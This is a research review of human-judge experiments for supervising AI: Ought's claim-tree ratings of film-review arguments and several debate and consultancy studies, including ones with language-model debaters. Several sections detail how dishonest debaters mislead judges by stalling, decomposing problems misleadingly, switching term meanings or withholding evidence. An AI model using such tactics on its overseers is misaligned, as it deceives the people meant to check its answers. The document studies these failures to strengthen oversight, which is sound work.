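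There are some signs that the contractors cared about the work. Ought thanked its participants for being flexible about new rules, for holding the organisation to account, and for sneaking jokes into their malicious answers. People who are bored or only interested in the money don't usually bother to add jokes. But these thanks come from an acknowledgement, where praise is expected, and they concern the participants who stayed.

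The two rounds can't show whether insiders keep to an assigned step better than contractors do, because the groups worked under different conditions. The insiders produced answers together in one-hour sessions, mostly under time limits, while the contractors evaluated answers when they chose, with a limit on how much they could read. Both groups had trouble settling on good general methods. Knowing the purpose of the research evidently didn't remove that difficulty, since the insiders never agreed on their norms and Ought's staff also found it hard to devise strategies. Shah concluded that people who supervise AI systems will need training to give the right kind of feedback.

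In 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task for its early experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether a simpler task would have worked or whether the mechanism was at fault. The findings seemed "brittle" and depended heavily on whether people were reading SAT passages, essays or film reviews.

In October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for questions about a short text. It decided that from then on its employees would devise the strategies and participants would only carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. Participants would no longer have to invent good questions, and Ought could look more closely at how well they performed one prescribed step.

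## Judging one step of an argument without the rest

Ought's next experiment, the claim-tree experiment, which it published in January 2020, gave participants a much narrower job than the 2019 game had. Ought's employees laid out the arguments in advance, and each judge rated one step at a time, without asking questions or seeing the other steps or the text that the argument was about.

### What a judge had to rate

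The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a randomly chosen review and wrote a root claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One root claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then put together evidence for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert read the review and added rebuttals, which had to be quotations.

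Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, judges also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert put subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, and judges rated each step separately. For each subclaim, judges were asked, "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" For the root claim, judges had to assume that all the subclaims were true and rate how likely the root claim was. Judges saw rebuttals in both cases and answered with a number from 0% to 100%.

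Judges had little to read. The supporting quotations could run to 200 characters, or about 35 words, and the rebuttals to another 200. The judge of a root claim at depth 2 saw up to 400 characters of subclaims.

Ought counted a root claim as true only if the judges accepted every step in its tree.

The experts made 51 trees. Ought analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. Of the 2,722 judgements, 826 were at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The trees had 207 steps at depth 2, so each of those steps had seven or eight judges on average.

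### Judges who disagreed about the same step

At depth 0, where judges saw no evidence, they could not tell which claims were true. Their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims, which is consistent with guessing.

Judges gave higher ratings to true claims than to false ones, so the quotations and subclaims they read did help. But judges who saw the same evidence often disagreed about whether a claim was likely to be true. Ought had expected to use ensembling to smooth out occasional errors and was surprised by how widely the ratings varied. It suggested making the task clearer and starting future experiments with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

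Much of the disagreement would probably have remained even with clearer instructions. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) gave people a similar task with much simpler material. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely one sentence was to be true given another, for example that traffic was worse than usual, given that there was an accident on the highway. They practised on five examples with feedback. The researchers discarded the responses of anyone who failed more than one attention check, which left 25 to 30 ratings for each of the 210 pairs of sentences.

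These ratings varied too, especially for conclusions that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. People didn't closely agree on a medium likelihood for any pair. They also tended to take longer on pairs they disagreed about. The correlation was weak (0.31), but it suggests that at least some of the disagreement came from difficult questions rather than carelessness.

The average ratings were nevertheless stable. When Kamath and colleagues had 30 new people rate 30 of the pairs, the new averages correlated at 0.98 with the old ones. A group of that size can apparently give a reliable average even when its members disagree. Ought had far fewer judges for each step, in some cases only four.

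Averaging judges' ratings can also hide real disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, showed each of about 500 sentence pairs to 50 people, who used a slider to rate whether the second sentence followed from the first. For some pairs, the ratings formed more than one cluster, and these clusters helped predict ratings the researchers had set aside. Disagreement often persisted when the researchers collected more ratings and when they varied the amount of context. If half the judges rate a step at 20% and the other half at 80%, the average of 50% matches neither group's rating, and recruiting more judges won't resolve the split.

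Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, traced such divisions to unclear sentences, gaps in the instructions and the habits of the people judging. In one example, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough and that about forty thousand people squeezed into it. Three of five judges thought it followed that the place doesn't hold many people, and the other two thought this contradicted what the speaker said. The judges had different ideas of how many people count as "many." Judges can disagree about a "progressive stance" in a similar way, since two of them can understand a quotation in the same way and still differ on how progressive a film has to be to fit that description.

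### The lean towards "true"

Ought's judges generally seemed to think claims were true. The average rating of most steps was above 50%, even for claims the experts had written as false. Some true claims got high ratings from almost everyone, but no false claim got low ratings as consistently. The experts also thought their false claims were more obviously false than the judges found them.

At depth 0, where judges saw only a claim, their median rating for false claims was 50%. They began to lean towards "true" when they saw an argument, and in every case an expert had chosen the subclaims and supporting quotations to make the claim look true. This lean therefore doesn't look like a simple habit of agreeing with whatever is on the screen.

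Some of the high ratings for false claims were also correct under the protocol. Suppose the false root claim is that the reviewer recommends a film, and the subclaim is that the reviewer calls it the best film of the year. A judge who has to assume that the subclaim is true should rate the root claim close to 100%. The mistake is in the subclaim, and another judge is responsible for catching it. Ought compared the ratings with the expert's own estimate of whether each claim was true, which doesn't separate these correct high ratings from judges' errors.

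### Evidence that was missing

One false root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had been distributed around the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about the interpretation of Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
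4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The first three subclaims are about politics, and the fourth is about the reviewer's excitement. None of them links that excitement to the politics. The reviewer was actually pleased that people around the world would see the film's artistic take on history.

To notice that part of the root claim has no support, a judge has to compare the claim with the subclaims part by part. This is harder than finding a false statement, because no sentence on the screen is wrong. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. A reviewer has no reason to write that the film's politics is not the reason for being excited.

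It's less clear how serious the judges' mistake was. They were rating how likely the claim was, and a reviewer who emphasises a film's politics and is excited about its spread might well be glad that the politics is spreading too. A rating of 60% would be defensible. But in its analysis of errors, Ought accepted a step if the 25th percentile of the step's ratings was above 50%, so this claim could be accepted even if the judges had considerable doubts about it.

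By this standard, Ought found nine false root claims that judges had wrongly accepted. Judges' failure to notice missing evidence contributed to eight of these errors, and overly complex steps contributed to eight. Both problems contributed to seven of the errors, so it's hard to tell whether judges would have noticed the missing evidence if the steps had been simpler.

Careful readers also accept unsupported details. In an example from Jiang and de Marneffe, the first sentence states that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty, compared with 35% of nonprofit beds. The second sentence adds that a report said so. The first sentence doesn't mention a report, yet 97 of 100 people, all of whom had passed several rounds of screening and training, judged that the second followed from it. The added detail hardly matters here, whereas the unsupported part of the claim about China makes that claim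 false. But a judge who is used to overlooking harmless additions may also overlook an important one.

People may also feel that they know enough when they don't. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another school. Some participants saw three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral piece of information. The others saw the neutral information and only the three arguments on one side. The two groups considered their information equally adequate, and the people with one-sided information were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 out of 100). People who saw only the arguments for merging were 33 percentage points more likely to recommend it than people who saw both sides.

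Some of the participants with one-sided information then read the missing arguments. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that support for merging became similar to that among people who had read all the arguments from the start. This gives some support to Ought's proposal to let the second expert write rebuttals as claims, because the expert could then tell judges what was missing. The comparison is limited because Ought's judges already saw rebuttals, while the people who read about the school had no sign that their article was one-sided.

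### Quotations that misled

Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. One supporting quotation described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents", and another called the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these lines could easily picture teenagers. But the reviewer was using "kids" and "brats" for immature adults in their twenties, which is fairly clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them is a college graduate.

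Ought described such cases with probabilities. Let *S* be the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full review. *P*(*S* | *q*) is above 0.6, while *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) is below 0.1. A judge who sees only *q* and answers 60% has followed the assigned step and answered reasonably. The result is still wrong because the rest of the review would have changed the answer.

The second expert was supposed to supply this context, but could quote only 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant details were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

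A suspicious judge could still have done better by considering how the expert chose the quotations. If the activists were in high school, the review would probably say so somewhere, and the expert would have quoted that line. Suppose the chance of such a quotation is 80% if the claim is true and zero if it is false. A judge who initially gives the claim a 60% probability has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The absence of a direct quotation multiplies these odds by 0.2, which gives 0.3, or a probability of about 23%.

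A judge who takes the quotations at face value would therefore answer 60%, while one who also considers what is missing would answer 23%. Both are paying attention and answering the question on the screen. This could account for some of the disagreement between judges, although Ought did not test it. Telling judges to consider which quotations they would expect if the claim were true might bring their ratings closer together.

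### Combining the ratings

Ought had turned to ensembling in 2019 so that a malicious expert would never win just because one participant made an avoidable mistake. In the claim-tree experiment, it combined the judges' ratings by passing a step if the rating at a chosen percentile was above a set threshold.

Suppose four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. These ratings have three gaps between them, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so the 25th percentile lies three-quarters of the way across the first gap, at 17.5%. That is below a threshold of 50%, so the step fails.

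Using a low percentile of the judges' ratings instead of the average helps correct for their lean towards "true". If four judges rate a step at 10%, 60%, 80% and 90%, the average is 60%, and the step would pass a threshold of 50%. The 25th percentile is 47.5%, so under that rule the step fails. This is a good outcome if the judge who answered 10% was the only one to notice missing evidence, but a bad one if that judge misread the claim. It's impossible to tell which happened from the ratings alone.

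Because every step must pass, one such mistake is enough to reject a true claim. Suppose a true claim has five valid steps, and judges accept each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The claim passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For the claim to pass 90% of the time, judges would have to accept each valid step about 98% of the time. The trees in the experiment were small, with an average of 4.2 steps at depth 2, and the problem would be worse in the larger trees that Ought hoped to use eventually.

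This rule makes false claims easier to reject, but judges sometimes reject them for the wrong reason. A false claim might have four valid steps, each of which judges accept 90% of the time, and one invalid step, which they miss half the time. The claim then gets through with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33%. Judges therefore reject it about two-thirds of the time, although they catch the flaw only half the time. The other rejections happen because a judge wrongly rejects a valid step.

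Rejecting a root claim because one subclaim fails makes sense if the root claim needs all of its subclaims. But if the subclaims are separate reasons for believing it, the root claim may still be true when one of them is false. For three of the true claims that judges rejected, Ought thought an overly specific subclaim was partly to blame.

### The most sceptical judge

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. It looked for the settings that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims that judges accept, while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%.

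For the ratings 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 1st percentile is 10.3%, which is almost the lowest rating. The most sceptical judge therefore decides almost alone whether a step passes. An average depth-2 tree had about 32 ratings, and almost any one of them could make the claim fail if it was below 23%.

Under these settings, judges accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true, for a precision of 0.91. There were 24 true claims in total, so recall was 0.42. Judges were right about 34 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.69. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

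A recall of 0.42 is possible even if most judges believed the true claims. If each of 32 independent ratings has a 3% chance of falling below the threshold, a true claim passes all of them with probability 0.97³², or 38%. A few misreadings or unusually strict judges would therefore be enough to get more than half of the true claims rejected. Each additional rating is another chance for a very low one, and Ought did not keep the number of judges constant, so some steps were harder to pass simply because more people had judged them.

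Other settings gave quite different results from the same ratings:

| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted (of 24) | False claims accepted (of 25) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the published rates. This gives eight accepted false claims for the third row, but Ought's analysis of errors lists nine.

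The settings also differ in the kind of doubt that makes a step fail. If four judges all rate a step at 40%, it passes with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, because nobody has strong doubts, but fails with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, because everyone has mild doubts. If the ratings are 10%, 90%, 90% and 90%, the 1st percentile is 12.4%, so the step fails under the first rule, but the 25th percentile is 70%, so it passes under the second.

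In this experiment, one participant's strong doubt separated true claims from false ones better than mild doubts shared by several participants. But Ought chose the settings for this analysis after seeing the ratings, so the results probably look better than they would with new trees. It had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but found it unhelpful because the new experiment was too different.

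The depth-0 results show that searching for the best settings can easily produce a high precision. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, yet Ought found settings that gave a precision of 1.0. With the 72nd percentile and a threshold of 59%, these judges accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true. At depth 2, judges accepted ten true claims and one false one, which is much harder to attribute to luck, but one more false claim would have reduced the precision from 0.91 to 0.83.

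Splitting an argument into more steps made little measurable difference. At depth 1, the best settings gave a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought did not conclude that depth 2 was better. The comparison also favored depth 2 in some ways, because judges of root claims saw more text there and Ought had told the experts to write claims that suited depth-2 trees.

The comparison is also flawed because Ought stated that it restricted its analysis to 49 trees, but its result tables for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51. Leaving out the two extra trees would put the depth-1 accuracy between 0.63 and 0.67, depending on which trees they were. This is still below the 0.69 at depth 2, but the gap might be as small as one tree.

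### When the tree was at fault

Judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims when Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Ought reviewed the trees for these claims and found that mistakes by the experts who wrote them contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections. Some experts chose evidence that wasn't clear enough, some wrote ambiguous claims, and some made subclaims too specific. Judges are supposed to give badly supported claims low ratings, even if the claims are true.

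Five of the 12 errors involved a root claim whose truth was ambiguous, and three of the nine claims labeled false that judges accepted were not necessarily false. The answer counted as correct in this experiment was the opinion of an expert who had read the review and felt at least 90% sure. For these trees, it would be unfair to count every disagreement with the expert as the judges' mistake.

In other cases, the experts had a good claim but no good way to support it in a small tree. One review describes a film about the indifference and hostility that decent people meet every day. The reviewer recounts how the main character deals with an old racist at work, gets stuck in traffic behind a smoking pickup truck, and has a stranger spoil the plot of her new book. Ought considered the paragraph positive, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so an expert who can quote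 only a sentence or two will struggle to show a judge that the paragraph is positive. Indirect or ambiguous evidence of this kind contributed to six of the 12 errors.

Ought didn't list a judge's mistake as a reason for any of these 12 errors. Judges may still have made mistakes, since Ought assigned the reasons afterwards and a tree could have more than one. But Ought's own employees had written the trees, so it had no obvious motive to blame them instead of the judges. Judges were partly responsible for the false claims they accepted, because they overlooked missing evidence. But experts had given them complicated steps, and the rules prevented the second expert from explaining the problem.

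### Judges who had seen other steps

Many judges rated several steps of the same tree, so contamination was a risk throughout the experiment. Ought was concerned that the extra context would change these judges' ratings.

Contamination from rating other claims in the same tree could make the method look better than it was. In the tree about the film banned in China, a judge might first rate the subclaim that the reviewer was excited about the film's spread. If the quotations supporting that subclaim mentioned the film's artistry, the judge would know that the excitement was not about politics. When the same judge later rated the root claim, they could spot the gap that isolated judges missed. Contamination could also make the method look worse, because a judge who had found one subclaim convincing might trust the next one more than its evidence deserved.

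Besides scheduling around the problem, Ought kept anyone from seeing both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. It also excluded judgements from people who reported being contaminated, but even honest participants could get this wrong. A participant may know that a review looks familiar, but they can't easily know what rating they would have given if it hadn't. Someone who had forgotten the earlier step but kept a vague impression of the film might sincerely report no contamination.

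Ought also made the instructions for dealing with contamination slightly more specific during the experiment, in response to feedback from participants. Ought didn't think such changes meaningfully affected the results. Still, two people with the same knowledge of a tree might have reported it differently depending on when they took part.

A larger pool of participants would have made judges less likely to return to a tree they already knew, but the number of reviews also mattered. With 51 reviews, a judge could give at most 51 ratings without seeing the same review twice. Ought wanted more ratings for each step, and it wanted to give participants who contributed many hours a reliable stream of work. It therefore collected more judgements when it could, which made judges more likely to see a familiar tree again.

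## Judging whole debates

In the claim-tree experiment, someone had to rate every step, and the second expert couldn't explain what was wrong with a bad one. In a debate, two debaters can explain such flaws to the judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through such debates, with a human deciding which side gave the most true and useful information.

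Debate can also save a lot of checking. Suppose a main claim rests on three subclaims, each of these rests on three more, and each of those on another three. Without a debate, judges would have to check all 27 claims at the bottom. In a debate, the debater who disagrees picks the subclaim that looks false, and the other debater defends it. After three choices, the judge has only one claim to check, but relies on the debaters to have chosen well.

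In return, the judge has to keep track of a dispute between two people, one of whom may win if the judge gets confused.

### Motivated judges who could not decide

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI started with informal debates in which the debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters. They planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk and compare the workers' verdicts with the answers people gave before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which could be right or wrong.

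The team soon worried about the quality of the data. The workers tried to finish as fast as possible, and the team thought screening for smart workers didn't solve the problem.

The team then switched to better judges, who could also question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so low effort can't fully explain the wrong verdicts. If the team had kept using Mechanical Turk, it could have blamed every failure on hurried workers and might not have noticed that the debates were too hard to judge.

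The team simultaneously changed who the judges were and what they could do, and its account gives no accuracy figures for either group. The experimenter's observation that effort wasn't enough therefore doesn't show that hurrying is harmless, or how much effort helps.

The questions were difficult, and extra reading time doesn't easily fix that. Most came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. A judge who doesn't know this principle has to pick it out from other explanations that sound just as scientific.

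Barnes and colleagues eventually wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate.

### How dishonest debaters protected a bad argument

An honest debater should be able to find the flaw in the other side's argument and keep the debate on it. In the early debates, the dishonest debater often avoided discussing the flaw. They ignored some questions, and could also pretend to misunderstand a question or complain that it was too vague to answer. In one debate, the dishonest debater stalled in this way and added a new question, hoping to take control of the discussion.

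Judges found it hard to remember which objections the debaters had answered. Many debates turned into two people repeating the most convincing parts of their arguments in slightly different words. An attentive judge may notice that a debater hasn't answered a question, but honest debaters also get unclear questions sometimes. To know that a debater is faking confusion, the judge has to know that the question was clear, which may require expertise the judge lacks.

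Another tactic was to break the problem down in the wrong way and then make only true claims. In the ice-cube problem, for example, a dishonest debater might point out that the water level depends on how much space the ice cube takes up below the surface, that the bubble fills part of that space, and that the air escapes when the ice melts. All of these claims can be true, so a judge who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. Together they seem to imply that the level falls, but the melted ice takes up exactly as much space as the ice and air together took up below the surface, so the level stays the same.

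Barnes and colleagues thought that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the dishonest debater's explanation than when they gave their own for the dishonest debater to attack. The side that explained the problem first could decide which facts seemed relevant.

The hardest tactic to deal with was changing the meaning of a term. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, and that water therefore spills over the edge.

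Suppose 60 litres of ice and 30 litres of air are below the surface at first. Once the air is gone, the ice sinks until 90 litres of it are below the surface. The iceberg's displacement has increased from 60 to 90 litres if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but it was 90 litres all along if the term includes the air.

The argument depends on both meanings, and the dishonest debater could switch between them while giving replies that each made sense by themselves. When the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, the dishonest debater could talk about the ice alone. When the honest debater denied that water would spill over, the dishonest debater could talk about the whole iceberg, for which an increase in displacement would raise the water level.

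The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but had little space, and judges found such explanations hard to follow, so this worked only sometimes. Judges also couldn't rule against debaters for using ambiguous terms, because the character limit forced both sides to use them.

### What the new rules told judges to do

Barnes and colleagues responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Both debaters submit their arguments at the same time and then object to each other's claims. One disputed claim then becomes the topic of the next round.

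For example, a dishonest debater might claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The next round might be about whether there are four or five primes up to 10, and the one after that about whether there are one or two greater than 5 and up to 10. Even a judge who knows little mathematics can check that 7 is the only one.

To stop the dishonest debater from changing the meaning of "between", the rules let debaters cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. People can't be copied, so the human debaters relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters returned to the earlier round, settled what the opponent had meant, and continued from there. The judge didn't have to read the cross-examination unless a debater quoted it.

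The judge's instructions changed too. Judges should start by assuming that at least one debater is completely honest. If they find compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled them, that debater should lose. If both debaters agree on a claim, judges can accept it as true. Judges should decide only who won the final round, although they may read the earlier rounds for context.

The instructions told judges to decide the debate by its final round rather than by which debater made the better case overall. A debater who gave four strong reasons but lost the final round over a small point about primes would lose the debate, even though a judge who weighed everything might prefer that debater. Barnes and colleagues expected judges to find it easier to detect a lie than to compare two long arguments about an unfamiliar subject.

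They knew that both debaters might be dishonest, but they replied that the rule only has to make honesty the best strategy. If a perfectly honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, a debater who wants to win should be honest, and it doesn't matter how judges would decide between two liars.

The rule can still lead a careful judge to the wrong answer. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Her dishonest side had a long argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. When she argued the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. She also had a simpler argument for the right answer, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion. A judge comparing the two arguments might have preferred the simpler one, but a judge following the rules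 could have accepted the wrong answer because nobody had shown a mistake in the argument for it.

The team was also unsure what judges should conclude when a debater concedes an opponent's objection instead of challenging it. If a debate ended because no disputed objections were left, the team told judges to take into account that the debaters had conceded every objection and raised no others. But it was "pretty sure" that these instructions weren't correct, since an honest debater might concede an objection just because challenging it would lower the chance of winning.

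The team didn't measure how often judges followed these instructions, so some judges may have continued to vote for whoever seemed more convincing overall.

### Ninety seconds with a story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) measured some of the things that Barnes and colleagues had only remarked on. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they recruited 194 judges on Mechanical Turk. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which they could look at for 90 seconds. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read less than a tenth of the story in that time.

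Every judge worked under three conditions at different times, but never saw the same question twice. In one condition, judges saw only the story. In another, they also saw short extracts that hired writers had chosen to support each answer. In the last, they saw the extracts and an argument for each answer. The writers didn't respond to each other, so this was a debate with only opening statements.

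The extracts helped and the arguments didn't. Judges were most accurate with the story and extracts, and least accurate with the story alone.

Judges earned $0.15 for each task and another $0.40 for a correct answer, which was meant to discourage guessing. But a judge who guessed would be right half the time and earn $0.35 on average, while one who was right 65% of the time would earn $0.41, only $0.06 more for an extra minute of work. Most judges still took their time. The median was 69 seconds when they had only the story and 57 seconds when they had everything. Parrish and colleagues also used test questions to check that judges were paying attention.

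Judges who spent more time on average were not more accurate. This compares different people, though, so slower judges may have been weaker readers who needed the time. In pilot tests, the researchers tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference between them. They suggested that even 120 seconds might be too short, leaving judges as rushed as they were with 60.

Ninety-one judges later answered a survey. Those who reported reading the extracts had been more accurate, but under this time limit it made no significant difference whether judges had read the arguments or ignored them. A quarter distrusted the arguments, and this didn't affect their accuracy either.

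A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges more time and a second round. The researchers selected 32 freelancers from 144 applicants and kept the better 16 after a pilot. In the pilot, these judges took a median of 73 seconds over the first arguments and 56 over the counter-arguments. The main experiment allowed five minutes for each judgement, so most judges had plenty of time.

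The arguments still didn't help. After both rounds, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% for judges with arguments, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. Some questions were matters of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers could be defended.

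Judges could also abstain, but many seemed reluctant to. At first, abstaining earned $0.15, while a fully confident answer earned $0.60 if right and lost $0.60 if wrong. A judge who was 55% sure would make only $0.06 on average from a fully confident answer. Judges nevertheless reported more confidence than the researchers expected. In a survey, several said that they didn't like to appear indecisive, or that they thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct.

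These judges were trying to do the job well, but they understood it differently from the researchers. Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that abstaining paid better on average unless a judge was at least 75% sure. They also explained that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task, and promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. Abstentions rose from about 7% to between 20% and 26%, and wrong answers fell to about 13%. The researchers made these changes together, so it isn't clear whether the money or the explanation mattered more.

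### Judges who stopped too soon

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found the first clear benefit from debate with human judges, in an experiment that hid the story from the judges. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges over several months. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted, which revealed 3.5% of the story on average.

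After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a randomly chosen answer. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Michael and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and listed the causes, often more than one per debate. In 38% of these debates, the judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater exploited a mistaken intuition of the judge's, and in 17%, the judge misread or misinterpreted the question.

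In another 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could respond to the other's claims. In 8%, the judge had changed sides and then ended the debate immediately, so the debaters could not correct the new reasoning.

These judges had some reason to stop. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they continued the debate. The penalty for continuing was small, however. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect to gain from another round that raises this confidence to 92%. The researchers had expected the small penalty to keep judges going until they were very sure or saw no point in continuing. They suggested afterwards that another round took time and effort, which they hadn't included in the calculation. The judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score,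 so they didn't lose money by continuing.

Overconfidence also lowered judges' scores. A judge who immediately gives each answer 50% scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scores about −0.07 for giving the right answer 95% and about −4.3 for giving it 5%. In consultancies with human experts, the average score was −1.24, so judges would have done better by giving each answer 50% at the start. The average in debates was −0.89. When judges in debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time.

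Michael and colleagues asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Unlike Barnes and colleagues, they didn't tell judges to rule against anyone they caught lying, because honest debaters make mistakes too. Judges still usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie.

That was usually sensible but sometimes failed. In some debates, the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied. In others, the honest debater had misread the story, and in at least one case they lied because it seemed like a good tactic. This is the best evidence from these experiments that judges adopted a rule of their own, which happened to be close to the one OpenAI had written down.

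In consultancies, the judges' main problem was getting information. More than half of the wrong verdicts involved a dishonest consultant who withheld the important evidence. In feedback sessions, participants advised each other to ask for long quotations from the beginning and end of the story, or from parts the consultant hadn't mentioned. They also warned each other not to trust an expert just for answering the judge's questions.

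### Careless judges or weak debaters?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* describes a larger experiment with language models as debaters. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 for the main test, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. The judges were right about 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

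Khan and colleagues fixed each debate at three rounds, partly because the New York University judges had stopped too early. They examined all 161 wrong verdicts. The table compares their results for debates with those of the earlier experiment. A dash means the researchers didn't list that cause.

| Cause of a wrong verdict in a debate | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
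| Judge overlooked or misread something important | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | – |
| Judge chose the wrong answer by accident | – | 4% |
| Honest debater used the evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't properly answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | – | 26% |

The most common problem in both experiments was that honest debaters failed to use good evidence. Often the story contained a quotation that would have settled the question, but the debater didn't find it. A careful judge can easily reach the wrong verdict in such a debate, just as judges of claim trees could when they saw misleading quotations.

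Inattention was a smaller problem. Judges in the New York University experiment got about 24 debates wrong, and inattention contributed to 38% of these, or about nine debates, which is 6% of all those they judged. In the later experiment, judges got 12% of debates wrong and inattention contributed to a quarter of these, or 3% of all debates. These figures exclude careless judges who happened to choose the right answer, so judges must have been inattentive somewhat more often.

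In the New York University experiment, inattention contributed to wrong verdicts in about 6% of debates and 5% of consultancies. It contributed to a larger share of the wrong verdicts in debates (38%) than in consultancies (20%) because judges made more mistakes in consultancies, mostly for other reasons. The larger share is therefore not evidence that debates make judges less attentive.

The researchers in both experiments assigned these causes themselves, after they knew which verdicts were wrong. Someone who already knows the answer may find an argument "clear" that wasn't clear to the judge, so some of the mistakes the researchers attributed to inattention may have happened because the arguments were hard to judge.

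When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence of several judges for each answer, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This suggests that the judges didn't all fail on the same hard questions, because combining their verdicts would then have helped much less. The researchers couldn't tell, however, whether the combined verdicts corrected for lapses by individual judges or for weak performances by the honest debater in some debates.

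Judges were as accurate when they only read a finished transcript as when they could comment and ask questions after each round. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. Judges may not have known what to ask, as in Ought's 2019 game, or the debaters may already have been covering the important points.

Sixteen of the 21 judges described their approach in a survey partway through the project. Thirteen relied mostly on quotations, which fits the finding that badly chosen quotations were the main cause of wrong verdicts. Twelve found debates easier to judge than consultancies. None said they usually decided after the first round, although the New York University judges sometimes did when the rules let them stop there.

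These judges were also more cautious, and in debates they tended to be right more often than their stated confidence suggested. When the researchers kept only the verdicts with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. The response scale stopped at 95%, which prevented the most extreme overconfidence.

### Newcomers who judge a single debate

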